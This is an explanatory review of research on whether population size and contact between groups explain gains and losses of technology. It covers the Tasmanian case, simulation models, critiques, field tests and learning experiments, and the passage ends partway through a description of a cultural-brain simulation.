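Henrich developed the model to explain a puzzle in the archaeology of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia when the sea was lower. Henrich put their arrival at about 34,000 years ago, but *Study suggests Tasmanian Aboriginal people managed Country using fire* (Morse, 2024) reports evidence that they were burning vegetation to manage the land more than 41,000 years ago. Rising seas cut the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, eventually leaving about 200 km of water, and after the bridge was cut Tasmanians could learn only from one another.

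By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, according to the records Henrich uses. Aboriginal people on the Australian mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. Europeans may have failed to record some Tasmanian tools, but archaeologists have found direct evidence that Tasmanians stopped practicing at least one craft, making bone tools. They were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared altogether about 3,500 years ago.

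Tasmanians may have lost warm clothing along with bone tools, because they probably used some of those tools to make it. Meanwhile, their stone tools became somewhat smaller and finer. Henrich's model can produce both changes if the population falls below the critical size, N*, for bone tools but stays above it for stone tools. About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived, but Henrich estimates an effective population size of about 800. He leaves out children and older people who were unlikely to take up new practices, and assumes that men and women learned different crafts.

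Other supposed losses are less certain. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by 3,800 years ago, and most archaeologists take this to mean that people stopped fishing. The archaeologist Everett Bassett argued that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replied that people kept butchering seals after the fish bones disappeared. An old claim that Tasmanians could not make fire is doubtful, as Henrich acknowledges. The evidence from before the sea rose is also uneven, with many known sites in the southwest but no undisputed ones in the east (Cosgrove, Webb and colleagues, 2024, *The archaeology of eastern Lutruwita (Tasmania)*).

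Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up these practices because they had better options. Grease and ochre on the skin might have kept people warmer than clothes in a wet, cold climate, and fishing might have been a waste of time when there were seals and seabirds to eat. Read (2006) asks in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* whether Tasmanian technology was simply adequate.

Henrich tests this explanation by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where people lived in similar conditions. Tierra del Fuego is colder than Tasmania and just as windy, and its people also hunted seals, birds and land animals and gathered shellfish. But the Yahgan and the Ona, two of its peoples, fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed skins into capes and leggings, and greased their clothes as well as their bodies. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven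 tools, four of which they made only for that purpose. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and they kept in contact with larger populations to the north.

The comparison makes it hard to blame a cold, maritime climate for the loss of so many different tools. It is weaker evidence that population was the cause, since the two places also had different animals, materials and histories. A survey of the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples supports Henrich more directly. Tasmanians tied for last place with the Tiwi, who also lived on islands with little outside contact, but in a tropical climate. But two isolated populations are a small sample.

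The tools may also have been lost by chance. If only a few people know how to make a barbed spear, they may all die before teaching anyone else. Henrich objects that people should then have lost simple tools as well as complex ones, and should have reinvented some of them over the thousands of years that followed. His model can explain why the lost tools were not reinvented. An inventive person might make a good fishhook, but the next generation would copy it badly and the improvement would soon be lost. Archaeologists might never find traces of such short-lived inventions, so this part of his explanation is hard to test.

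Nobody has measured α or β for a Tasmanian tool or knows how many people were learning from one another before the sea rose, so for any skill that disappeared, one can choose values that put N* between the old population and the new one. The model therefore shows only that isolation could have caused the losses without any decline in intelligence. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate α and β by having people learn to make the tools.

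### Groups in contact

Few populations have been as isolated as Tasmania's. In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended Henrich's model to many small groups with people moving between them. They averaged the results of 100 runs, each lasting 100 generations. In these simulations, as Vaesen (2012) explains in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, each child first copies a parent. The child can then copy a more skilled adult, and is most likely to choose the most skilled, but keeps the new version only if it is better. Vaesen found that a larger population no longer had an advantage when children instead chose the second adult at random or followed the majority.

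Powell and colleagues found that adding groups increased skill up to about 50 groups and made little difference after that. Beyond that number, skill depended on how closely the groups were in contact, which depended on how densely they were packed and how far people moved. Children can copy a newcomer who is better at something than anyone in their group, so movement between groups had the same effect as enlarging an isolated group. It helped most with the hardest skills.

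They also divided the simulated world into two neighbouring regions, one with ten times the density of groups. Average skill stayed higher in the denser region even though people could cross the border. When the regions were equally dense but people in one moved ten times as far, average skill was higher in the region with more movement. So people of equal ability could have had quite different technology at the same time in different parts of Africa or Asia.

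Powell and colleagues then compared the model with the dates when modern behaviour appeared. They used population sizes estimated from DNA that children inherit from their mothers. When the Upper Palaeolithic began in Europe 45,000 years ago, the estimated effective population there was about 2,900, or roughly one person per 3,000 square kilometres. Sub-Saharan Africa reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, not long before ornaments and engravings became more common there. The Middle East and North Africa reached it about 40,000 years ago, which also fits the archaeology reasonably well.

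The match is less precise than it looks. The estimate for Europe ranges from about 280 to 15,900, and a different value would change the date for Africa. Geneticists' "effective population" measures how many people passed on their genes, which may differ from how many learned from one another.

The dates for the rest of Asia fit badly. Southern Asia should have reached the necessary density about 52,000 years ago, but the first archaeological evidence of modern behaviour there is from about 30,000 years ago. Northern and central Asia should have reached it about 40,000 years ago, but the first site with the full set of practices is from about 22,000 years ago. Powell and colleagues suggest that the genetic method overestimated these populations because people there did not form a single intermarrying population, as the method assumes. Alternatively, southern Asia may have had enough people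 but too little contact between groups. The second explanation agrees with their simulations, but without a separate measure of contact it could explain almost any mismatch.

Population density also fails to explain why modern practices became rare in Africa between about 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, because the genetic estimates show no fall in population at that time. Powell and colleagues reply that their method might miss a temporary fall, and that the climate was getting worse. There is some evidence that people had largely abandoned the South African Howiesons Poort sites by about 60,000 years ago. But the repeated loss of these practices was among the best reasons to doubt that a single genetic change explained them, and so far the population explanation can account for that loss only by assuming a decline that the genetic data don't show.

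### How population and technology affect each other

More people can improve technology, which in turn feeds more people. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) examines this feedback, starting with how quickly a population can fill the available land. A population that starts at 1% of what the land can support, and can grow by up to 1% a year, reaches 99% of that limit in about 920 years. If an invention such as the bow then doubles the food supply, the population reaches 99% of the new limit in about another 460 years.

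These periods are short for Stone Age archaeology, where dates are often uncertain by thousands of years. Archaeologists may therefore find that a dense population and advanced tools appeared together but be unable to tell which came first. Richerson and colleagues expect that population growth usually followed innovation, at least on the timescales archaeologists can see. If so, the European population density that Powell and colleagues treat as necessary for modern behaviour could have been partly a result of that behaviour.

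This feedback could also produce two stable outcomes in the same environment. A large population can maintain complex tools that get it enough food to stay large, while a small population keeps losing such tools and so stays small. A long run of good conditions might move a population from the small state to the large one, where it could then remain through moderately bad conditions that would have prevented the move. A severe enough decline would send it back. Practices could therefore appear, last for thousands of years and vanish without any change in people's brains.

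Richerson and colleagues suggest that successful hunters sometimes caused this decline themselves. Better weapons allowed the population to grow until people had killed too many of the animals they relied on, and then both the population and its technology collapsed. They propose that western Eurasia escaped this cycle because herds could recover in the far northeast, where people could not yet live. They acknowledge that many parts of their account rest on disputed evidence or speculation.

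They also argue that population size is not the most important influence on whether knowledge survives. Another influence is the share of older adults, who have had more time to learn and to teach. In one study that estimated age from tooth wear, Upper Palaeolithic remains included about 2.1 older adults for every younger one, compared with 0.35 among European Neanderthals. In southwestern Asia, where Neanderthals and modern humans used similar tools, the ratio was about 1 for both, although the sample was small. Longer lives may have helped people keep complex skills, or those skills may have helped people live longer.

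In the equations Richerson and colleagues solve, the rate of innovation does not depend on the number of people, so they do not test whether larger populations invent more. They expect that adding this effect would make growth accelerate, and eventually cause a population explosion once technology improved about as fast as people could multiply. Something like this happened over the last two centuries, but the feedback then weakened because birth rates fell in countries that had grown rich. Further gains in technology raised incomes there instead of adding many more people.

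## Do the evidence and the experiments support the population models?

Henrich's model and Powell's extension of it show how a large population could keep skills that a small one loses, but they don't show that real populations behave this way. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the models work only if people learn in an unrealistic way, and that the models' predictions fit the evidence badly. Henrich and eight co-authors, including Boyd, Powell, Shennan and Thomas, replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the critics had misread the models and ignored most of the evidence for them.

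Both groups were partly defending their own work. Collard had taken part in five of the eight field studies that the critics relied on, and several of Henrich's co-authors had run the studies and experiments cited in the reply.

### Who people learn from

In Henrich's model, everyone copies the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues tried other rules. Population size made no difference to skill when each person copied only a parent, or when people did whatever most others were doing (conformist copying). When people copied someone at random, population size mattered only within a limited range.

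Henrich and colleagues replied that these are extreme cases. In Henrich's original paper, the critical population size, N*, stayed the same even when people mostly copied a parent, as long as they sometimes copied the best person. Henrich and colleagues also thought pure conformity unlikely for technology. In experiments where people could copy either the majority or the most successful, they tended to copy the most successful if some options gave clearly better results than others.

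However, that paper assumed no average loss of skill between parent and child. The population in the earlier example needed about 1,670 people to keep improving. If children fall as far short of a parent as other learners do of the best person, that number rises to roughly 5,600 when 30% of learners copy the best person, and to about 167,000 when only 1% do. So any share of success-based copying does produce a threshold, but a prehistoric population might have been far too small to reach it.

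It therefore matters how much foragers learn from skilled people outside the family. Vaesen and colleagues cited several studies in which parents were the main teachers. Henrich and colleagues pointed out that people asked whom they learned from often name whoever taught them first. The Aka, foragers in Central Africa, said they had learned most skills from the parent of the same sex, but the same study found that young men learned hunting from great elephant hunters and healing from prestigious shamans. The Aka had also recently taken up the crossbow, which they could not have learned from parents alone. Another researcher compared food taboos in the Congo Basin and found that people learned them from their parents as adolescents, then revised them after age 20, influenced by people outside the family.

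These cases make parent-only copying implausible, at least for skills in which some people are much better than others. They are weaker evidence that learners pick out the best person. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from some of the field studies whether learners were guided by success, prestige or simply age.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the model is meant to explain. Vaesen pointed out in 2012 that assuming learners always choose the best teacher is cautious when explaining a loss of skill, because if skill declines even then, it will surely decline when they choose worse teachers. The same assumption is generous when explaining progress, as Powell and colleagues wanted to do. Even when Vaesen kept their rule, under which learners favour more skilled adults, a population of 1,000 could sustain skills hardly more complex than those of a population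 of 250.

Vaesen also replaced Henrich's lopsided curve of learners' skill with a bell curve, and found that population size still had an effect, but a weaker one. With the copying spread, β, at 1, increasing the number of learners from 800 to 4,000 raises the expected skill of the best learner by 1.6 units on Henrich's curve, but by only about 0.6 on a bell curve with the same variance.

Henrich and colleagues describe a rare measurement of the real curve. Bell (2015) followed women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique, and their skills fitted the lopsided curve better than the bell curve. Bell also estimated the copying loss and copying spread, and found that a community could plausibly lose the technique if its teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost it after Europeans arrived, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. But European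 contact also changed much else in Tonga, so the loss does not show that too few people were learning to weave.

### From worse skills to simpler tools

Even if average skill declines, people may not give up a tool. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets. Disease kills some of its members, the survivors make worse nets, and the catch falls to 90. The population explanation requires the survivors to switch to an easier tool, such as a hand line. But a smaller community needs fewer fish, so it could keep using the nets. It could also trade for food or spend more time practising. Neither Henrich's model nor Powell's includes practice, although research on expertise finds that it has a large effect on skill.

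Henrich and colleagues answer that partial knowledge is often useless. People who forget how to make a bowstring lose the use of the bow entirely, and soon have no reason to remember how to make arrows. This argument works well for bows but poorly for nets, which still catch fish if some of the knots are bad. Isolated populations should therefore lose tools that fail when one part is missing sooner than tools that get worse gradually.

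Researchers also mean different things by complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* notes that some models measure complexity by how useful a practice is, others by how inaccurately people copy it, and others by how many elements it has. These measures need not change together. For example, a harpoon with ten floats has more parts than one with two, but would be harder to use.

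### Problems with the archaeological record

The critics' best argument about Tasmania is that Tasmanians stopped making bone points but kept skills that Vaesen and colleagues consider harder. To make a bone point, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters when Europeans arrived. If the population had become too small to preserve the simpler skill, it should have lost the harder ones too. Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper, but suggested looking at the whole set of techniques to which bone tools belonged. Sewing fitted clothes, for example, may be much harder than making the point that pierces the skins. If Tasmanians had once sewn such clothes, which is likely but unproven, a population that was too small could still explain the loss.

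Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, also challenged the contrast between two dozen Tasmanian tools and hundreds on the mainland. The mainland figure was a rough total for several peoples combined. Systematic counts of food-getting tools for five Aboriginal peoples range only from 11, for the Tasmanians and the Tiwi, to 16. Collard and colleagues conclude that Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but not exceptional. However, the toolkits differed much more in complexity than in number of tools. The Tasmanian tools had 15 parts in all and the Tiwi tools 14, while the totals for the other three peoples were between 32 and 63.

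Newer population estimates, from whole genomes, also cast doubt on Powell's comparison of population estimates with the arrival of modern behaviour. They suggest that modern practices appeared in Africa while the population was shrinking, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and reached Europe when the population there was unusually low. Henrich and colleagues reply that such methods can confuse the size of a population with how divided it is. When groups stop intermarrying, the population as a whole keeps more genetic variety, which looks like growth in the estimates. But people in divided groups have fewer others to learn from, so the genetic estimate could rise just as the number of people in contact falls.

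This objection to the critics' evidence is fair, but it also weakens the evidence of Powell and colleagues, who had used the same kind of estimate. The reply defends their estimates only for regions where other evidence suggests that people mixed.

Shell sizes offer a way to check past population size without relying on genes. When more people gather shellfish, fewer live long enough to grow large. Teresa Steele and Richard Klein, who proposed the mutation explanation for modern behaviour, found no change in the size of shells from South African sites until the Later Stone Age. Beads and engravings had appeared and disappeared by then, apparently without much change in population. The shells can indicate how heavily people used the coast, but not how often they met other groups.

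### Toolkits and environmental risk

Data on recent peoples allow a more direct test. The main alternative explanation to population size is environmental risk. Where food might run out, people have more reason to make specialised tools, which tend to have more parts. An Inuit hunter may attach floats to a harpoon so that a wounded seal cannot easily dive and escape.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Kline and Boyd studied the marine foraging tools of 10 fishing and farming peoples around the time of early European contact. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, with more parts per tool. This remained true after Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each people.

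Islands are good places to test the theory because the sea limits whom people can learn from. But a sample of 10 is small, and the data, as described on RDocumentation, record contact with other islands only as "low" or "high". *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that neither these data nor the Tasmanian record supports the population model.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports a later, larger test with 40 farming and herding peoples from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts. Rainfall and temperature, the measures of risk, had no significant effect. Collard has been one of the theory's main critics, so this result is harder to attribute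 to bias in its favor.

Studies of hunter-gatherers mostly found the opposite. These are the eight tests that the critics counted, all of which compared population with at least one other explanation:

| What the researchers studied | Effect of population size? | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Marine tools of 10 peoples in Oceania | Yes | Effect remained after allowing for risk |
| Tools of 40 farming and herding peoples | Yes | No effect of risk |
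| Tools of 20 hunter-gatherer peoples | No | Risk mattered |
| Same 20 peoples, with extra measures | No | Risk and movement mattered |
| Tools of 49 hunter-gatherer peoples | No, after allowing for risk and movement | Risk mattered |
| Items and techniques of 85 hunter-gatherer peoples in western North America | No | Risk mattered |
| Types of stone point in Texas over more than 12,000 years | No | Global temperature mattered |
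| A switch from nets to hooks in California, 950–700 years ago | No | A change in costs and benefits fitted better |

On this basis, Collard and colleagues (2016) say that more than two-thirds of tests, six out of eight, do not support the population hypothesis. But the six are not independent, because the studies of 20 and 49 hunter-gatherer peoples use the same or similar data. Henrich and colleagues also argue that the Californian case does not test the hypothesis. That seems too harsh, because the study did compare predictions. Population density fell, as the population explanation requires, but a gradual loss of skill should have sent people slowly back to something they already knew. Instead, they changed quickly to a new kind of hook. Still, if one counts the three overlapping studies once and leaves out California, two tests support the hypothesis and three do not.

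A count of this kind is also a crude way to combine results, because it ignores how precise each study is. A study of 20 peoples with unreliable population figures could easily miss a moderate effect, so a null result from it is much weaker evidence against an effect than a precise estimate close to zero.

### Heads and learners

Henrich and colleagues' main objection to the hunter-gatherer studies is that they used head counts of local groups, while the models concern effective population size, the number of people who learn from one another. The western North American sample treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, fought as allies and met for yearly rituals. Farther west, shell money and basket designs travelled across large regions. A group of a few hundred people might therefore have learned from many thousands.

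The head counts are also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared the usual source for these studies with another specialist's figures for 15 peoples, most of them Californian, and only one figure matched. The North Foothills Yokuts numbered 360 in one source and 3,900 in the other. Errors this large would tend to hide a real effect of population.

The critics replied that the studies of farmers also took most of their population figures from ethnographers, and still found an effect. But the hunter-gatherer figures often describe only parts of a people, some with fewer than 100 members. The farming sample includes whole nations, such as Korea and Rwanda, and small islands, such as Tikopia, where a head count is probably closer to the number of people in contact with one another.

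Collard and colleagues (2016) have a better argument from geography. Hunter-gatherers' toolkits tend to be more complex where the land produces less food. If population were the real cause, effective populations would have to be larger on less productive land, where population density is known to be lower. It is therefore hard to dismiss the effect of risk as a mistake in counting. But population could still have an additional effect, and density is an imperfect guide to how much contact people have. In Powell's simulations, people who moved farther kept more skill at the same density, and foragers on less productive land may travel a long way.

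If supporters can attribute every unfavourable result to contact that nobody measured, no field study could count against the theory. They also accept some counts of local population. Henrich and colleagues say that counting the tools in American cities couldn't test the theory, because tools circulate between cities, yet they cite the finding that larger cities produce more patents. They explain that much know-how, unlike a finished product, stays where the people are. That is reasonable, but researchers need to decide which population is relevant before they see the result.

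Measuring contact in advance would make the theory testable. Collard and colleagues tested for contact by checking whether neighbouring peoples had similar numbers of tools, and found little relationship. But two peoples could each have 20 tools and not share one of them, so the proportion of tools they have in common is a better measure. Jordan and Shennan used it for many of the same western North American peoples and found that neighbours had more similar technology, even after allowing for their environments. Researchers could use such data to estimate how many people each group learned from. If well-connected groups then had no better toolkits than isolated groups in similar environments, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

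Languages provide another partial solution, because people who cannot understand one another adopt few of each other's words. In Polynesia, languages with more speakers gained new basic words faster, and those with fewer speakers lost words faster. This fits the idea that small populations forget more. But a new word for "fish" is not an improvement the way a better net is, so the result is weak evidence about whether larger populations make more progress.

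### Why farmers might differ from foragers

Collard and colleagues (2013) offer three explanations for how the results for farmers and hunter-gatherers could both be correct. Risk may matter more to people who depend on wild food. Hunter-gatherers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would protect small groups from losing it. Or population may matter only above some threshold. The largest hunter-gatherer group in the early study had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming groups were much larger.

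The last explanation fits badly with Powell's model, in which the benefit of additional people nearly disappears once the population reaches 250. Henrich's model allows a benefit at any size, but each doubling of the population adds only the same fixed amount.

Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialisation would also produce the correlation between population and complex tools. A larger society can support full-time potters and blacksmiths, who practise one craft for years and don't need to learn the others. Specialisation would even reduce the number of people learning each craft, because only future blacksmiths learn from blacksmiths. Neither study of farmers controlled for it. Henrich and colleagues don't regard specialisation as a rival explanation, because they think it arises partly when accumulated knowledge outgrows what one person can learn. The distinction still matters for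 the models, because if specialists explain the result, the benefit of a large population comes from practice and division of labour as well as from a better chance of finding an exceptional learner.

### Nets, knots and paper planes

Experiments avoid the problem of counting, because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated and valuable fishing net. Players could then see the others' scores and choose one person's work to examine. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on arrowheads. As *Complexity and technological evolution* observes, this shows that a larger group can help people maintain a complex technology, but not that it makes technology more complex.

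In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues passed two skills, image editing and knot tying, along a chain of learners who could learn from either one or five people in the previous round. Learners with five possible teachers maintained more skill. In the image-editing task, they combined what they learned from several people, though they copied the most successful one most closely. In the knot-tying task, nearly all of them chose to watch only one person, which is closer to what Henrich's model assumes.

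Other experiments found no such benefit. Caldwell and Millen (2010) had people make paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or three others, and the number of others made no difference to how far people's own planes flew. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for the number to matter. But people had the same total time to study the planes however many there were, so those who saw three had less time for each.

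Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, corrected this problem in a larger experiment with 543 students. Each student studied every plane made by one, two or four people in the previous round, with the same average time per plane, and then built one. A comparison group worked alone, each person building eight planes. The change in average flight distance from the first round to the eighth was:

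| Whose planes people saw | Change in flight distance |
|---|---|
| Only their own | +1.38 m |
| One other person's | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's | −0.23 m |

The larger groups did have the advantages they have in the population models. Their planes varied more, and the best plane in the first round flew farther. People in every condition also copied good planes more closely than bad ones. But the more planes people had seen, the less their own resembled any of them. Fay and colleagues suggest that comparing several designs overloaded people's memory. People may also have been combining designs, since the planes in larger groups had more folds.

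Henrich's model is consistent with this result if seeing more people's work makes copying harder. Copying the best of four people instead of a single person raises the teacher's expected skill by β ln 4, or about 1.4β. The larger group does worse if having to study all four increases the copying loss, α, by more than that. In the experiments on nets and knots, people could ignore poor work. Fay and colleagues prevented this to isolate the effect of the number of people.

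Eight people in a chain achieved about as much as one student who worked alone and kept trying, so the experiment did not produce cumulative culture in the strict sense of something no individual could have invented alone. The comparison is uneven because each person in the chain built only one plane, and a few minutes with a simple object may be too little to show what accumulation can do.

In some other experiments, larger groups invented systems of signs that were more efficient and easier for newcomers to learn, provided people talked to one partner at a time. Each person then had to judge only one alternative, and a good sign could still spread through the whole group.

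### Contact and variety

*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* describes several ways population could affect a people's stock of tools. A larger group includes more potential inventors. It also has more people who know each technique, so it is less likely to lose a technique by chance. Groups that have developed different techniques can combine them when they meet.

Groups can combine techniques only if their techniques differ, and too much contact can remove the differences. If everyone can see who is doing best, everyone copies that person, and nobody continues with an approach that looks worse now but would be useful later. Derex and Boyd tested this in 2016 with a computer task in which some solutions could be reached only by combining others. Among groups of equal size, the fully connected ones quickly settled on similar solutions. Partly connected groups kept more variety and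 found complex solutions that the fully connected groups never reached.

Powell's model could not have produced this result because it represents skill as a single number, so a newcomer can be more or less skilled than the local people but cannot have different skills. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, populations develop separate sets of skills, and people who move between them bring these skills together, which leads to further inventions. Some of those inventions make it possible to feed more people, and the larger population then supports still more skills.

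The evidence does not support the claim that a larger number of people is enough by itself. Most hunter-gatherer studies found no effect of population size, and the larger groups in Fay's experiment did worse. The evidence moderately supports the claim that people keep difficult skills better when more of them can find and copy someone skilled. The findings from Oceania and the experiments on nets and knots fit this claim, and the hunter-gatherer studies don't refute it because they did not measure contact properly. The claim that new discoveries also require some separation between groups has less support, mainly from one experiment and a few models, and none of the eight field tests examined it.

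The two better-supported claims can imply different ideal amounts of contact between groups. If two villages are each about to lose their last good canoe-builder, they would do best to learn from each other as much as possible. But if they are still developing different kinds of canoe, they might do better to visit only now and then.

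## Are humans better thinkers than other apes, or better learners from others?

The population models might explain why some groups of people had better tools than others, but not why chimpanzees, however many there are, have never built a canoe. Individual humans must differ from chimpanzees in some way, and researchers disagree about whether the main difference is the ability to reason or the ability to learn from others.

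### Reasoning, inherited know-how and technical understanding

Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, argues that people succeed by reasoning about cause and effect. Animals and plants can improve their defences, such as speed, armour and poisons, only over many generations, but a person can invent a trap in an afternoon. One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people. The hunters filled a burrow with smoke and sealed the other entrances where it came out. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man pushed a knotted vine into the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where it ended. They dug there and found the armadillo.

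Pinker accepts that the hunters inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest. He also gives large roles to cooperation and language, partly because people can share what they know without losing it.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, agree that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but doubt that anyone is smart enough to work out alone how to live in the Arctic. For example, the Central Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows. A long bow needs better wood, so they made short, curved ones and lashed a web of sinew to the back, because sinew withstands stretching better than wood does. Boyd and colleagues think designs like this come from many small changes that people kept because they worked, often without knowing why.

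In a third account, proposed in 2020, the cognitive scientists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that technology accumulates only because people have technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects act on one another. A learner watching a bow-maker sees hands moving and wood coming off, but to make an equally good bow from a different piece of wood, the learner has to understand that a thinner limb bends more easily. Learners get ideas from other people's tools, but each learner has to figure out how those tools work.

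These accounts all include both reasoning and social learning. They differ most clearly over whether a technology can keep improving without its users understanding it any better.

### Children and apes

If humans are simply more intelligent than other apes, young children should do better than apes on every kind of mental task. In 2007, Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. The sample was 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, according to *Cultural intelligence hypothesis*, a summary of the study. The tests included physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool, and social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

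Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, children got about 74% right and the apes about half as many. Tomasello and Moll (2010) take this uneven result as evidence against a general difference in intelligence. Moll (2017) describes a task on which apes did better than preschool children. Orangutans added mouthfuls of water to a narrow tube to raise a peanut that was floating out of reach at the bottom.

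The result shows that humans differ from apes in social skills before they differ much in physical reasoning. It doesn't settle whether adults reason about the physical world better than chimpanzees, because a child of two and a half has many years of development ahead. That development might come partly from a slowly maturing brain and partly from what other people teach.

David Leavens and other critics also object that the children had grown up in human families and that the testers were human, so the apes had to read the signals of another species. In 1993, Tomasello and colleagues found that chimpanzees raised by people copied actions on objects about as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children, and much better than chimpanzees raised by their mothers. Part of the gap in social skills may therefore come from upbringing.

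### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In 1845, the British explorer John Franklin sailed for the Arctic with two ships and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. All 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, as Boyd notes in *Culture*. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for centuries, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen's Norwegian crew survived two winters on the same island from 1903. They learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds.

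Franklin's men had other disadvantages. Lead from their tinned food may have poisoned them, and their large party needed far more game than the small Netsilik groups did. Boyd and colleagues give a better example, the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who already knew the country. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears. They remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing skills, and the Polar Inuit learned them at once.

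These cases are good evidence that intelligent, highly motivated people cannot quickly replace what earlier generations learned. But they compare humans only with other humans. A chimpanzee brought up among the Netsilik would not have learned to build a kayak either, so the cases cannot show whether better reasoning or better copying separates people from apes.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

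In 2019, researchers used an experiment with students in Lille, France, to test whether people can improve a technology without understanding it better. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding four weights along its spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Average speed rose along the chains from about 124 metres per hour to 146, close to the maximum of about 154. But on a ten-question test of how the wheel worked, the first students in the chains averaged 4.6 and the last 4.5.

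In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on whether the wheel was top-heavy at the start, and most theories covered only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

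The experiment shows that people can improve a device without being able to explain it, but it doesn't show that they can do so without reasoning. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which allows 20,736 designs, and a chain tried only 25. The students tended to place the weights where a wheel would start faster, rather than at random, so they had useful intuitions even if they did poorly on the test.

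The sample was also too small to rule out a modest gain in understanding, of up to a quarter of a point per student in the chain, or one point out of ten by the end. In 2021, Osiurak and colleagues published a partial replication in which understanding did rise as the wheels got faster. They concluded that technical reasoning helps people acquire and improve a technology. Together, the two studies don't settle how much understanding usually grows, and findings about a simple wheel may not apply to a bow or a kayak.

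Food taboos in Fiji give clearer evidence that a practice can spread without a shared explanation. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid several kinds of seafood that are often toxic. According to Boyd and colleagues, women in the same community share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. But this is a favourable case for the cultural account, because people can't see a toxin working the way they can see a bow bend.

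Reasoning, copying and luck can all contribute to one invention. In 1824, a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to stop his kayak veering off course while he aimed a gun. He reasoned his way to the right kind of device, a partly submerged wooden plate fixed to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters made cruder copies and hid them under the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates worked, though nobody had reasoned that they belonged underwater, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into a proper keel.

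### Why copying alone does not help

Boyd and colleagues explain that copying won't make a population any better off in the long run if its only benefit is to save individuals the effort of working things out.

Suppose that knowing the right way to find food is worth 10 units, and learning it alone uses up 4, so individual learners end up with 6. The first few copiers get the full 10, so copying spreads. More people then copy someone who was also copying, and their information is more likely to be out of date. Copying stops spreading when only 60% of copiers have the right behaviour, because copiers then average 6 too, and the population is no better off than it was before anyone copied.

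A population can escape this trap if people copy only when their own evidence is poor, if they add small improvements to what they copy, or if they choose successful people to learn from. Small improvements are easier to find than large ones. Half of very small random changes to an imperfect bow might make it better, while most large ones would ruin it. A learner who starts from a good bow needs only small changes, not the large ones needed to make a bow from nothing.

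### How brains and culture could grow together

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated how brains might evolve when animals can learn both alone and from others. The hypothesis is that brains grew because they store and manage useful knowledge, whichever way an animal acquires it. The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 agents. Their brains are small, they know nothing, and in the main runs they learn only by themselves. Each generation then goes through four stages:

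1. Surviving agents have offspring, who inherit their brain size and learning tendencies with occasional mutations. Agents who know more tend to have more offspring.
2. Each newborn learns alone or copies its parent. Later it may learn alone again or copy another adult, and it keeps the new knowledge only if it is an improvement.
3. One agent in ten moves to another group.
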